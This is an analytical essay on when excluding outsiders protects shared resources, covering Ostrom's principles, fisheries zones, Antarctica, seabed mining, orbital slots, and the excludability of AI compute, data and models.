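*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that had evaluated Ostrom's design principles, directly or indirectly, and concluded that the evidence supports them well. Ostrom reported that an earlier version of the review covered more than 100 studies, and that in two-thirds of them, the systems that lasted had most of the principles and the systems that failed did not.

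The review also led Cox and his co-authors to divide the first principle in two, because a boundary around the users is different from a boundary around the resource. A village may know which families are allowed to use a forest without knowing where the forest ends, or know where it ends without knowing who is allowed to use it. They also divided the second and fourth principles.

Some researchers had found the principles inadequate, often because they interpreted them rigidly and saw that successful systems were more flexible. This is a fair objection to the idea that every shared resource needs a fixed list of users. For example, herders may let their neighbours onto a pasture during a drought and expect the same favour later. But the herders still decide whom to admit. Their boundary is flexible because they sometimes choose not to use their right to exclude, unlike on a pasture where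 they could not refuse anyone.

The evidence has two limits. First, it shows that clear boundaries tend to go with lasting systems, but not that the boundaries cause them to last. A group with a healthy fishery may have more money and more reason to guard it. Second, most of these systems are small and lie within one country. The seventh principle relies on a government above the users that can recognise their rights, as the Maine legislature did for the Monhegan lobstermen. States have no such government above them, so a group of states that wants to exclude others must either get the outsiders to accept its boundary or defend it alone.

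### Why exclusion suits some goods and not others

Exclusion has looked useful so far, but only in a model where use depletes the resource. Barkin and Rashchupkina (2017) argue in *Public Goods, Common Pool Resources, and International Law* that writers on international law often overlook whether use depletes a resource. These writers tend to call anything that requires international cooperation a public good, but many of these things are common-pool resources, which create different problems and need different legal arrangements.

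The difference between public goods and common-pool resources matters most when deciding whether to exclude people. Making exclusion easy turns a public good into a club good and a common-pool resource into a private good. Excluding people from a public good such as a storm forecast wastes it, because once the forecast has been produced, another listener costs nothing and takes nothing from the rest. If the weather service restricts it to subscribers, everyone else loses the warning and the subscribers learn nothing extra. With a common-pool resource such as a stock of fish, each boat kept out leaves more for the others, so exclusion may save the resource.

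However, someone has to pay for the forecast before anyone can hear it. If too few people would pay voluntarily, charging subscribers may be the only way to fund it, just as a duty on ships paid for the Scottish lighthouses, and a forecast for some is better than no forecast. The waste argument is therefore strongest when the good already exists or taxes can pay for it.

The second qualification is that "private" can mean private to one owner or to a group. If one owner gets the fish, the problem of overuse is solved, as in the first row of the table. If a group gets them, the fish are private only in relation to outsiders. The five crews behind their fence still share a common-pool resource as long as they find it hard to control one another's fishing, and without rules they still lose 160.

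The two kinds of good also differ in how much harm a state can do by refusing to cooperate. *Turning Commons into Clubs* points out that a sufficiently motivated group of states can provide a public good without the rest, although less of it than would be ideal. If five countries pay for a storm-warning satellite and a sixth listens without paying, the five still get the same warnings. With a common-pool resource, the sixth country can undo what the other five have achieved, as the newcomer to the bay did.

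One remedy in *Turning Commons into Clubs* is for states to regulate at a point where they can exclude users. It is hard to police pollution across an ocean, especially from ships that fly the flags of countries with weak rules. But ships need ports, and a port can refuse entry. By admitting only ships that meet the rules, states can use access to their ports, which is a club good, to protect the ocean, which is a common-pool resource they don't control. This works only if users need the club good and can't easily switch to ports that don't apply the rules.

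### The costs of exclusion

The fence in the model was free, but real exclusion requires patrols, inspectors or courts. The crews make 360 with a fence and an agreement and 200 with neither, so they would do better to give up both if guarding the bay and checking on each other cost more than 160.

The fence alone may be worth much less. When entry costs 50, the members can already make about 335 by fishing just enough to keep outsiders away, so a fence adds only about 25. When entry costs 20, a fence adds about 100, and when entry is free, it adds the full 360. Exclusion is worth most where outsiders can get in most easily, which is often also where it costs most to keep them out. This is the basic difficulty with common-pool resources, and in some cases any fence may cost more than it adds. The lobster crews in southern Maine seem to have reached that conclusion when they decided that sharing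 would hurt them less than endless trap-cutting.

A legal boundary may achieve very little without enforcement. Hayes (2006) compared 76 forests that governments had legally protected with 87 other forests that people used for various purposes, and found no statistical difference in vegetation density as rated by foresters and ecologists. By contrast, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom (2005) studied 178 groups of forest users and found a strong link between how much a group monitored its forest and how dense the forest was. These comparisons do not prove that monitoring made the forests denser, and governments may have chosen to protect forests that were already in danger. But the findings fit the distinction between having the right to exclude people and being able to do so.

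Exclusion also harms the people it keeps out. In the model, the newcomer would have made 40 after paying to enter, and it loses that to the fence. The members gain 180, so they could pay the newcomer 60 to stay out and everyone would be better off than if it had entered. But paying one outsider gives others a reason to threaten to enter too. The members would need to decide who has a genuine claim before they could afford to compensate anyone.

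They cannot use the model to decide that, because the total surplus does not depend on who the members are. If two of the five crews expelled the other three, they would earn 160 each instead of 40, without any agreement to fish less, and the total surplus would rise from 200 to 320. A single crew that drove out everyone else would produce the ideal result of 360. On efficiency alone, a powerful user could justify shutting out almost anyone, including people whose families had fished in the bay for generations. English lords could have made a similar argument for taking over common land for their sheep.

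Ostrom's third principle offers some protection because it lets most of the people affected by the rules help make them. But it conflicts with the first principle, which calls for clear boundaries, when the group is deciding where to draw the boundary. People who lose access are among those most affected by that decision, yet the same decision takes away their vote. The principles include no method for choosing the first members.

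Ignoring these claims can also make exclusion more expensive. Ostrom concluded from her work on forests that a forest's condition depends partly on whether its users see the management system as legitimate and fair. People who believe a boundary takes what is theirs have more reason to cross it secretly, and the members then have to pay for more guards.

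## How have states dealt with exclusion at sea, in Antarctica and in orbit?

States that want to keep others out have had to claim boundaries and get other states to respect them. The most successful claim began in 1947, when Chile and Peru declared control over the sea up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from their coasts. Ecuador joined them in 1952. American tuna crews ignored the claims, and Ecuador seized dozens of their boats. In the North Atlantic, Icelandic patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers in a series of "cod wars", which ended in 1976 when Britain accepted Iceland's 200-mile limit.

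### Fisheries inside the 200-mile limit

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned these claims into a general rule. A coastal state may declare an exclusive economic zone up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, in which it controls the fish, oil and other natural resources. Foreign ships and aircraft may still cross the zone. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, outsiders keep the right of access but lose any right to withdraw fish.

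The coastal state sets the annual catch limit for fish in its zone. If its own boats cannot catch that much, it is supposed to offer the surplus to other states. But the state itself estimates the surplus, so this duty has little force. The state's officers may board and arrest foreign boats, though they must release boat and crew promptly once the owner posts a bond.

The zones cover a little over a third of the ocean but supply over 90 per cent of the marine catch by most estimates, because fish are most plentiful in shallower water near land. Before the zones existed, most of these grounds were open to any country's fleet. In *Property Rights and the Protection of Global Marine Resources* (2019), the economist Gabriel Englander used ships' tracking signals to test whether the boundaries keep foreign boats out. He found 81 per cent less fishing by unauthorised foreign boats just inside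 the zones than just outside them. Some crews probably switch off their transponders before they cross the line, so the real difference may be smaller.

Keeping foreign fleets out didn't always protect fish stocks. In 1968 a mostly foreign fleet took about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada declared its 200-mile zone in 1977 and sent most of the foreign trawlers away. It then encouraged its own industry to expand, and it set quotas based on stock estimates that proved far too high. By 1992 the cod had collapsed, and the government closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. Colder water and foreign boats just beyond the limit may have contributed, but most of the fishing in those years was Canadian. The commercial fishery reopened only in 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

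The United States made a similar mistake and later corrected it. After it declared its own zone, New England's boats overfished the cod and haddock that foreign trawlers had left. Congress tightened the law in 1996, and in 2006 it required annual catch limits for nearly all federally managed fish stocks. About 50 stocks have recovered since 2000.

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Review of the State of World Marine Fishery Resources* (2025) shows how much the results vary:

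| Stocks | Share fished within sustainable limits |
|---|---|
| North-east Pacific, largely in US and Canadian waters | 93% |
| Tunas, in national zones and on the high seas | 87% |
| All assessed stocks | 65% |
| South-east Pacific, off Chile, Peru and Ecuador | 46% |
| Mediterranean and Black Sea | 35% |
| Deep-sea species, many of them on the high seas | 29% |

These figures count stocks rather than tonnes, so a region's biggest fishery may be healthier than its average. Still, stocks off the coast where the 200-mile claim began are in worse condition than the world average, which suggests that the zone alone is not enough to protect them. The Mediterranean result fits the case for exclusion better. Many of its coastal states were slow to declare full zones, so for a long time the high seas began close to shore. But the Mediterranean also has many small boats and weak enforcement, either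 of which could explain the result.

Many fish cross the boundaries between zones. McWhinnie (2009), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries*, compared more than 200 stocks and found that stocks shared by several countries are more prone to overfishing. The model of the bay predicts the same result if countries take the place of crews.

### Newcomers on the high seas

Outside the zones, every state has the right to let its boats fish. After the United States and the Soviet Union closed their own waters in the Bering Sea, a pocket of high seas remained between them, which fishermen called the Donut Hole. Trawlers from Japan, South Korea, Poland and China gathered there to catch pollock. Their catch fell from about 1.4 million tonnes in 1989 to about 10,000 tonnes in 1992. The fishing states then agreed to stop, but the pollock have never recovered enough for fishing to resume.

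Groups of states try to manage high-seas fish stocks through regional fisheries bodies, which set catch limits and divide them among their members. Under a 1995 UN agreement that strengthened these bodies, states are supposed to keep their boats away from a managed stock unless they belong to the body or agree to apply its rules. The bodies must also be open to any state with a "real interest" in the fishery. But the agreement binds only the states that have joined it, so a shipowner can avoid these rules by registering a boat in a country that has not.

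A state that applies to join once a stock has recovered is like the newcomer to the bay, except that it has a legal right to fish. Giving it a generous quota encourages other states to apply too, but a state offered almost nothing may do better to stay outside and fish without a quota. Economists call this the new member problem.

The 1995 agreement lists factors for members to weigh, such as the state of the stock and the needs of developing countries, but gives no formula. In 1999 the body for the north-west Atlantic told prospective members that it had already allocated its main stocks in full, so they could expect to fish mainly for new species or from a small quota for "others". This approach protects the stocks if outsiders accept it, but it also lets the states that fished most heavily in the past keep the largest shares.

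*Failing the High Seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) found that about two-thirds of the stocks under these bodies were depleted or overexploited. The record has improved since, at least for tuna. The Atlantic tuna commission cut its quota for eastern bluefin to 13,500 tonnes for 2010, and by 2023 the stock had grown enough for it to allow about 40,000 tonnes. The commission had also put pressure on outsiders in the 1990s by telling its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose boats were ignoring its rules. Trade limits, which the ozone treaty also uses against outsiders, worked here because the best market for bluefin was Japan, a member.

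Eight Pacific island states sell foreign boats the right to fish for tuna in their zones by the day. Their yearly income from these sales rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million by the end of the decade. From 2010 they also made their licences conditional on a boat staying out of certain pockets of high seas between the zones. The states have no right to close those pockets, but tuna companies accept the condition, much as ships accept a port's pollution rules, because they need the states' waters more than the pockets.

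### A vote in Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven of which already claimed parts of the continent. The treaty doesn't require its parties to recognise these claims or give them up, but they may not make new ones while it is in force. Any member of the United Nations may join.

Joining the Antarctic Treaty doesn't by itself give a state a vote. Apart from the original twelve, a party can vote only while it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for example by building a station or sending an expedition. The voting states decide by consensus, so each has a veto, and they judge whether an applicant has done enough research. By 2025 the treaty had 58 parties, of which 29 could vote. At the 2024 meeting, Canada and Belarus both failed to get the consensus they needed to become voting members.

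The Antarctic Treaty's research requirement for voting is expensive to meet, since a polar station costs a lot to build and supply. States that don't meet it have no vote, but they can still operate in Antarctica. Pakistan set up a station there in 1991, two decades before it joined the treaty. The voting states could have objected, but they had no court or police force to enforce an objection.

Malaysia challenged this arrangement at the United Nations in 1982, when its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the General Assembly that the uninhabited continent should belong to the international community. The next year Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put the "Question of Antarctica" on the Assembly's agenda. They objected that a small group of mostly rich states, along with apartheid South Africa, was running a continent in which every country had an interest. The group was also negotiating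 rules for mining there, so the dispute was partly about who would profit.

The treaty's members replied that any state could join, and that their system had kept Antarctica free of weapons and war. They argued that the frozen claims might revive if the UN replaced it. For years most of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica, and its resolutions did not change the treaty. But the members did give more states a vote in their decisions. The number of voting parties rose from 14 at the start of 1983 to 26 by the end of 1990, and the new ones included India, Brazil and China. Those three were the developing countries best able to lead a campaign against the treaty, and having a vote gave them less reason to do so. Malaysia itself joined in 2011, without a vote.

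The mining rules never took effect. The voting states adopted them in 1988, but Australia and France then refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining altogether. The ban protected the continent from the members, who were the states most able to exploit it. Accepting it also meant giving up fairly little, since nobody had found a deposit worth mining under the ice.

Fishing in the surrounding ocean is a harder test because it is already profitable. A separate commission, which also works by consensus, limits the catch of krill, a small crustacean that whales and penguins eat. In 2025 the fleet reached the limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the season closed early. But the year before, the members had failed to renew a rule that spread the catch across several areas. China and Russia have also repeatedly blocked new marine reserves. A small membership doesn't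 make agreement easier if any member wants the resource enough to use its veto.

### The common heritage of the deep seabed

Lumps of metal called polymetallic nodules lie on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, in a region known as the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie beyond national jurisdiction, so the common heritage principle in the Law of the Sea convention applies to them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) sets out the elements of this principle, each of which affects a state or company that wants the nodules:

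| What the convention requires | What it means for a would-be miner |
|---|---|
| No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the area or its resources | Arriving first gives no title |
| Activities must benefit humankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing states | It must work under rules made on everyone's behalf |
| All states, including landlocked ones, may use the area, for peaceful purposes only | No one may turn it away because of its nationality |
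| States must share the economic benefits equitably | It cannot keep all the proceeds |

A company needs permission to lift a nodule from the seabed beneath the high seas, unlike a crew catching tuna in the water above. In *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space*, Freeman (2025) describes common heritage as common property, concerned with fair distribution rather than access. It is an unusual kind of common property because all of humanity owns it, so people can be excluded only for lacking a licence, not for being outsiders.

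The right to exclude mining companies from the international seabed belongs to the International Seabed Authority, an organisation in Jamaica whose members are about 170 states and the European Union. A company needs a member state to sponsor it before it can apply. A commission of experts reviews its plan of work, and a council of 36 states decides whether to approve it. The company then has the sole right to explore its area for nodules. An applicant from a rich country usually has to survey enough seabed for two mines and give up half, which the Authority reserves for developing states or for the Enterprise, its own future mining arm.

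According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors but has not yet allowed commercial mining. After three decades, it therefore has no mining profits to share. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from the German research institute RIFS, reports that negotiations on the mining rules will continue into 2027. Some members want to finish quickly, while 46 countries have called for a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the risks. Many contractors have slowed their exploration and blame the lack of rules.

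Nauru and Tonga sponsored two companies that obtained exploration contracts in the reserved areas in 2011 and 2012. Both companies are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, so most of the profit from seabed set aside for developing countries may go to investors elsewhere.

### Seabed mining outside the Authority

The United States voted for the 1970 General Assembly declaration that called the deep seabed a common heritage, but it refused to sign the 1982 convention. President Reagan objected in particular to the seabed rules, which limited production, required companies to transfer technology and gave the United States no assured seat on the council. A 1994 agreement removed or softened most of these provisions. President Clinton signed it, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

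Congress had already passed a seabed mining act in 1980, as a stopgap during the negotiations. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. According to the Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began in January 2026 to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day. It asked for 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, partly overlapping areas that its sister companies hold under contracts with the Authority.

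NOAA has not yet issued the mining permit. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported on 9 November that the company expected a decision by mid-December. According to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), that decision is only whether to certify the application, and an environmental review would follow. The company hopes to complete the process in early 2027. NOAA has also certified the company's application for exploration alone. Conservation groups sued over that certification on 30 September because the agency had not released the relevant documents for public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

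It is unclear whether the American route is lawful. A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, and the United States has stayed out of this one for over forty years. But nearly every other state accepts that no one may take seabed minerals except through the Authority, and many lawyers think this rule has become customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, called unilateral mining a violation of international law. The Authority's members have not agreed on how to respond. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that in July 2026 they put off deciding whether to ask an international tribunal for its opinion and agreed to keep working on the question between sessions.

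The Authority has no ships to stop a miner. It can investigate its contractors, but it must follow proper procedure. When it investigated whether the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries had broken their contracts, the companies took the Authority to the tribunal's seabed chamber. In July 2026 the chamber ordered the Authority to give them the information they had asked for, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The order protects the companies' right to a fair process and does not decide whether they broke their contracts.

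An American permit would also be weak because the 1980 act disclaims any sovereignty over the seabed, and a permit keeps out only other Americans and the companies of countries that have agreed to recognise it. If a Chinese ship began to collect nodules on the same patch, American law would give the permit holder no right to send it away. The company could also have trouble selling its metal, because buyers or refineries in countries that belong to the Authority may not want to handle it. The United States alone cannot offer a mining company the years of secure possession it needs to recover its costs, but the Authority can.

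Mining also stirs up clouds of sediment, and this pollution drifts out of the area licensed under the act. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage in advance are separate from the rules on who gets the minerals. He argues that they bind the United States as customary law, even if it owes the Authority nothing for the nodules.

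### The high-seas biodiversity agreement

A further agreement under the Law of the Sea convention entered into force in January 2026. It lets its parties create protected areas on the high seas, by a three-quarters vote if they cannot reach consensus. Before this, no global body could create such areas across the high seas. The agreement also requires parties to assess the environmental effects of new activities there and to share benefits from the genetic material of marine organisms, which companies use to develop products such as drugs.

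The agreement binds only its parties, and a party that objects to a reserve on certain grounds can opt out of it. The agreement must also respect the existing fisheries bodies and the Seabed Authority, so a reserve will not by itself keep out fishing boats or mining machines that those bodies have allowed in. Its principles include both the common heritage of humankind and the freedoms of the high seas, so the old disagreement remains.

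### Slots and frequencies in orbit

A satellite in geostationary orbit needs a position and a radio frequency. If two satellites are close together and use the same frequency, their signals interfere. With a gap of two degrees between neighbours, for example, the orbit has room for only 180 satellites on one frequency.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with more than 190 member states, keeps the register of who uses which frequencies and orbits. For most frequencies the rule is first come, first served. A government files a plan on behalf of its operator, and the ITU publishes it. Governments that filed earlier can object if the new satellite would interfere with theirs, and the two sides negotiate changes. The government loses its place in the queue if it has not put the frequencies into use within seven years. Once the satellite is in place and transmitting,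 the ITU records it, and later arrivals must avoid interfering with it.

Developing countries feared that the best orbital positions would be taken before they could afford a satellite. The ITU's members therefore set some frequencies aside in the 1970s and 1980s and gave every country an allotment in them, whether or not it had a satellite. Outside those bands, a country with no space programme can still profit from filing early. Tonga applied for sixteen positions in the late 1980s, kept six after other users protested, and leased some of them to foreign companies.

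The ITU cannot shut down a satellite that breaks its rules. When Iran complained that the American company SpaceX was providing internet service in Iran without permission, the ITU's regulatory board took Iran's side, but terminals inside the country kept working. Operators mostly respect the register of geostationary slots because an operator who ignores it and transmits next to a rival will probably ruin its own signal as well, whereas an extra boat in a crowded bay still catches fish.

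In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial states, including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya, tried to replace this system with ownership. They argued that geostationary orbit exists because of the earth's gravity and is therefore not part of outer space. They claimed the parts of the orbit above their territory and said foreign satellites would need their consent to stay there. They proposed treating the parts above the high seas as the common heritage of mankind.

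No spacefaring power accepted the claim. Freeman cites the scholar Jason Beery, who argues that these powers described space as a global commons partly to avoid negotiating access with the equatorial countries. The declaration's argument from physics was weak, since gravity also holds the Moon in its orbit. But Ecuador's 200-mile maritime claim had looked nearly as weak to lawyers in 1952. Ecuador could enforce that claim by sending out patrol boats and arresting crews until other governments gave way, but it had no way to reach a satellite 36,000 kilometres up.

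### Rivalry between the United States and China

In low orbits, a few hundred kilometres up, the main risks are interference and collision. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) reports that the United States accounted for more than half of all launches there in 2025 and operates most of the working satellites in space. China has responded by filing plans with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites. Many may never be launched, and the ITU now cancels part of a filing if the operator falls behind on launches. But filing costs little compared with building a satellite, so each side has a reason to claim more than it can use.

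Neither the United States nor China has tried to ban the other from space, but each can make it harder to use. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, which created the largest cloud of space debris in history. Freeman writes that Washington took the test as a sign that a rising power could disrupt American access. Such debris partly excludes everyone from an orbit, including the state that created it, and no rule can restore their access.

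The United States and China lead separate programmes on the Moon. China is planning a research station with Russia. The American-led Artemis Accords, which 56 states had signed by July 2025, provide for "safety zones" around a state's operations to prevent accidental damage by others. Supporters of the zones point out that the Accords also commit their members to free access. Critics, some of them Chinese, see the zones as a way to fence off land that no one may own. Both could be right, depending on how large the zones are and how long they last. A zone of a few hundred metres around a lander is a reasonable precaution, but a zone of the same size around the only accessible ice in a crater would amount to possession.

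Barentine and Venkatesan find the same problem in the Outer Space Treaty. Because states must avoid harmful interference with one another's activities, whoever arrives first can choose the best site, and later arrivals have to work around it. The treaty has 118 parties but no real means of enforcing its terms or settling such disputes. The two governments now disagree about whether space is a global commons, but that disagreement affects latecomers less than earlier landings do.

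### When exclusion protected the resource

Excluding foreign boats helped fish stocks most where the state also limited its own boats. The United States eventually did this, and its stocks recovered. Canada's zone mainly moved the catch from foreign trawlers to Canadian ones, and the cod collapsed anyway. Even where the 200-mile zones saved fish, they also moved wealth from countries with distant-water fleets, such as Japan and Spain, to countries with long coastlines. Landlocked states gained almost nothing. Such a transfer may be fair, for instance when a small island state earns money from tuna in its own waters, but it does not in itself conserve fish.

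Seabed nodules grow by only a few millimetres in a million years, so no quota will let a mined field recover in any useful time. Deciding who may mine therefore settles who gets the metal and who pays for the damage. It protects the seabed only if the licence limits the damage or no one gets a licence. Likewise, a mining ban that covered the members protected Antarctica in a way that closing the membership could not.

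Outsiders who respected a boundary usually had something to lose by crossing it. Tuna companies wanted licences to fish in the Pacific islands' waters, and Panama's fleet wanted to sell to Japan. India and Brazil got a vote under the Antarctic Treaty, which they would have put at risk by attacking the treaty. The United States has so far lost little by staying outside the Seabed Authority, because its companies can apply to the US government to mine the same nodules and the Authority has not yet finished the rules it needs to permit mining.

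## Which parts of AI are used up by use, and which can be withheld?

Unlike fish and seabed nodules, AI does not occur in nature. Companies make it from several ingredients, and a proposal to share "AI" could mean sharing any one of them. A developer starts with training data, such as text from the web, and an algorithm, the procedure by which a system learns from the data. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre then carry out that procedure for weeks or months. "Compute" means this computing power and the chips that supply it. The result is a trained model, which is mostly a very large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, but most people use it over the internet on somebody else's chips.

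These parts belong in different cells of the economists' table:

| Part of AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | How easy is it to keep people out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data-centre time | Yes | Easy for the owner | Private good |
| Electricity | Yes | Easy, at the meter | Private good |
| Training data | No | Hard if published, easier if secret | Public good or club good |
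| Algorithms | No | Hard if published, easier if secret | Public good or club good |
| Closed model weights | No | Fairly easy while they stay secret | Club good |
| Open model weights | No | Practically impossible | Public good |
| Paid access to a model | Only when the servers are busy | Easy | Club good |
| Safety knowledge | No | Hard if published, easier if secret | Public good or club good |

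Chips, electricity, published data and open weights are not common-pool resources in Ostrom's sense, because none is both used up by use and hard to withhold. When one person uses chips or electricity, less is left for others, but the owners can refuse access. Published data and open weights are hard to withhold, but any number of people can use them without reducing the supply.

A chip that is running one company's program cannot run another's at the same moment, so chip time is subtractable. But it cannot be conserved like the fish in a commons. Fish left in the sea can breed, so restraint this year means more fish next year, whereas an idle hour on a chip is lost. The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Many people cannot get the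 compute they want, but that is a problem of who can buy it rather than of depletion.

Electricity is similarly a private good, since a utility can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay. But if a data centre pumps its cooling water from an aquifer, it is drawing on a groundwater basin, a standard example of a common-pool resource, and may leave less water for neighbouring wells. This is probably the closest parallel in the AI supply chain to Gordon's overfished bay, but it is a local problem that local water rules can address.

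Training data is not used up by use, so many companies can train models on the same web page. Copyright may give the page's publisher a right to refuse, but that right is hard to enforce because the publisher will struggle to find out who made a copy. A hospital's records are just as reusable, but the hospital can withhold them by keeping them on its own machines.

Paid access to a model is a club good until the servers fill up, because the provider can exclude people who don't pay and one subscriber's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot paused new subscriptions when it came close to its server limit. Existing subscribers were then competing for the same chips, and Moonshot managed the crowding by turning away new customers, which a fishing community on the open sea cannot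 do.

Safety knowledge, such as a test that reveals whether a model is concealing something, is as useful to the tenth company as to the first. A company can keep such a test secret, but that makes it harder for other developers to check their own models. Safety itself also depends on whether developers apply this knowledge.

### Why compute is easier to control than the rest

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is a particularly effective place for governments to intervene in AI. They base this on four properties, which they rate for each part of the process:

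| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Excludable** | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Quantifiable** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Made by a concentrated supply chain** | High | Low | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because the largest AI projects need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. A hacker may get in for a while, but the owner can expel them after noticing. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run.

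The supply chain is concentrated because very few companies can do the hardest steps. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build. The American company Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors that data centres used for AI.

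Data and algorithms instead have what some researchers call the "copy problem". Once someone has downloaded a paper, they can share copies almost for free, even if the original website deletes it. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Sastry and colleagues say that data and algorithms become "digital public goods" once published, whereas compute has the main attributes of a private good.

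The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the "medium" for a trained model's excludability covers both closed models and models whose weights have been released, which differ greatly. A developer can keep a closed model's weights on guarded servers, though a thief might still copy them, but nobody can withhold weights that are already on thousands of strangers' computers.

Unlike the others, the fourth property describes today's industry rather than compute itself. If a hundred companies made advanced chips, each owner could still lock its own data centre, but no government could easily stop another country from buying chips. "Excludable" can therefore mean that an owner can keep others off its machines or that one state can keep another from owning any. A good counts as private because of the owner's power to exclude. The state's power depends on the supply chain and could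 fade as more companies learn to make the chips.

Compute is by nature closer to a private good than to a common-pool resource. Ostrom did include mainframe computers among her man-made common-pool resources, and a university mainframe can fit her definition if every member of staff has an account and nobody meters the jobs. Each job then slows down the others, and there is no easy way to refuse one. But the university created that situation by handing out accounts, and it can end it by setting quotas. States could likewise create a shared resource by agreeing to pool their chips, whereas states that fish the same stock on the high seas already share it, whether or not they have agreed to.

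### Is every layer of AI a commons?

Garrido-Merchán appears to disagree in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides AI into five layers (data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) and argues that each is subtractable in some way that matters for governance. Copying a dataset takes nothing from it, but people have to clean it, document it, host it and defend its licence, and their time and servers are limited. A software library that nobody maintains stops working as the software around it changes. He builds on a 2007 book by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess, which applied the study of commons to knowledge.

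His best example is the benchmark, a set of test questions for comparing models. If developers train their models on the questions, the models can score well by remembering the answers, and the scores become less informative for everyone. This use depletes the benchmark, and it is hard to prevent when the questions are public, since anyone can copy them into their training data. A public benchmark is therefore closer to a true common-pool resource than anything in the first table above.

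The argument from upkeep is weaker for the other layers, because almost everything needs upkeep. A lighthouse keeper can't tend two lights at once, but the beam is still just as available to the next ship. An open dataset that decays because nobody will pay to maintain it has too few contributors, which is the usual problem with public goods, rather than too many users, as an overfished bay does. Limiting downloads would do little to help the dataset's maintainers, who need money.

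Garrido-Merchán also gives Ostrom's full definition at the start, but when he tests the five layers, he asks only whether they are subtractable, not whether it is difficult to exclude people from them. For compute, the omitted test decides whether it counts as a commons. He calls compute the most clearly rival of the five layers, but he also accepts Sastry and colleagues' account of how easily owners can withhold it. In his section on compute, he concludes that enclosure is "the default equilibrium" and that pooling is an exception people must deliberately build and defend. This is very close to saying that compute is not a commons until an institution makes it one.

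The National AI Research Resource, a US scheme, is meant to give researchers access to computing power and data from federal sources. The European Union's EuroHPC programme pools publicly owned supercomputers, and since 2024 it has offered some of their capacity for AI training through centres called AI Factories. Garrido-Merchán calls the US scheme a "quasi-commons" because administrators, rather than users, decide who is eligible and how much time they get. He finds EuroHPC similarly far from self-government. Neither programme faces Hardin's problem, since its operators can refuse access to anyone.

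He also describes a way to cooperate without pooling chips. In federated learning, several hospitals can train one model together while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. Each hospital does its share of the computation and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. The hospitals share the model, and they still have to decide who may use it and whether to publish it.

Much of the disagreement is about what "commons" means. Garrido-Merchán calls an institution a commons if a defined community has the power to make decisions about a resource, whatever type of good the resource is. Frischmann and colleagues use the word in a similar way. In this sense, a community can run a data centre as a commons, just as villagers can own a locked granary together. Garrido-Merchán shows that people can govern compute this way, but the physical nature of compute doesn't determine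 whether they should. That is a question about fairness or power, such as whether a few companies ought to decide what gets built.

### How well can a state keep chips out of another country?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes those controls the best test of exclusion between states. Smugglers have evaded them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Court cases and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

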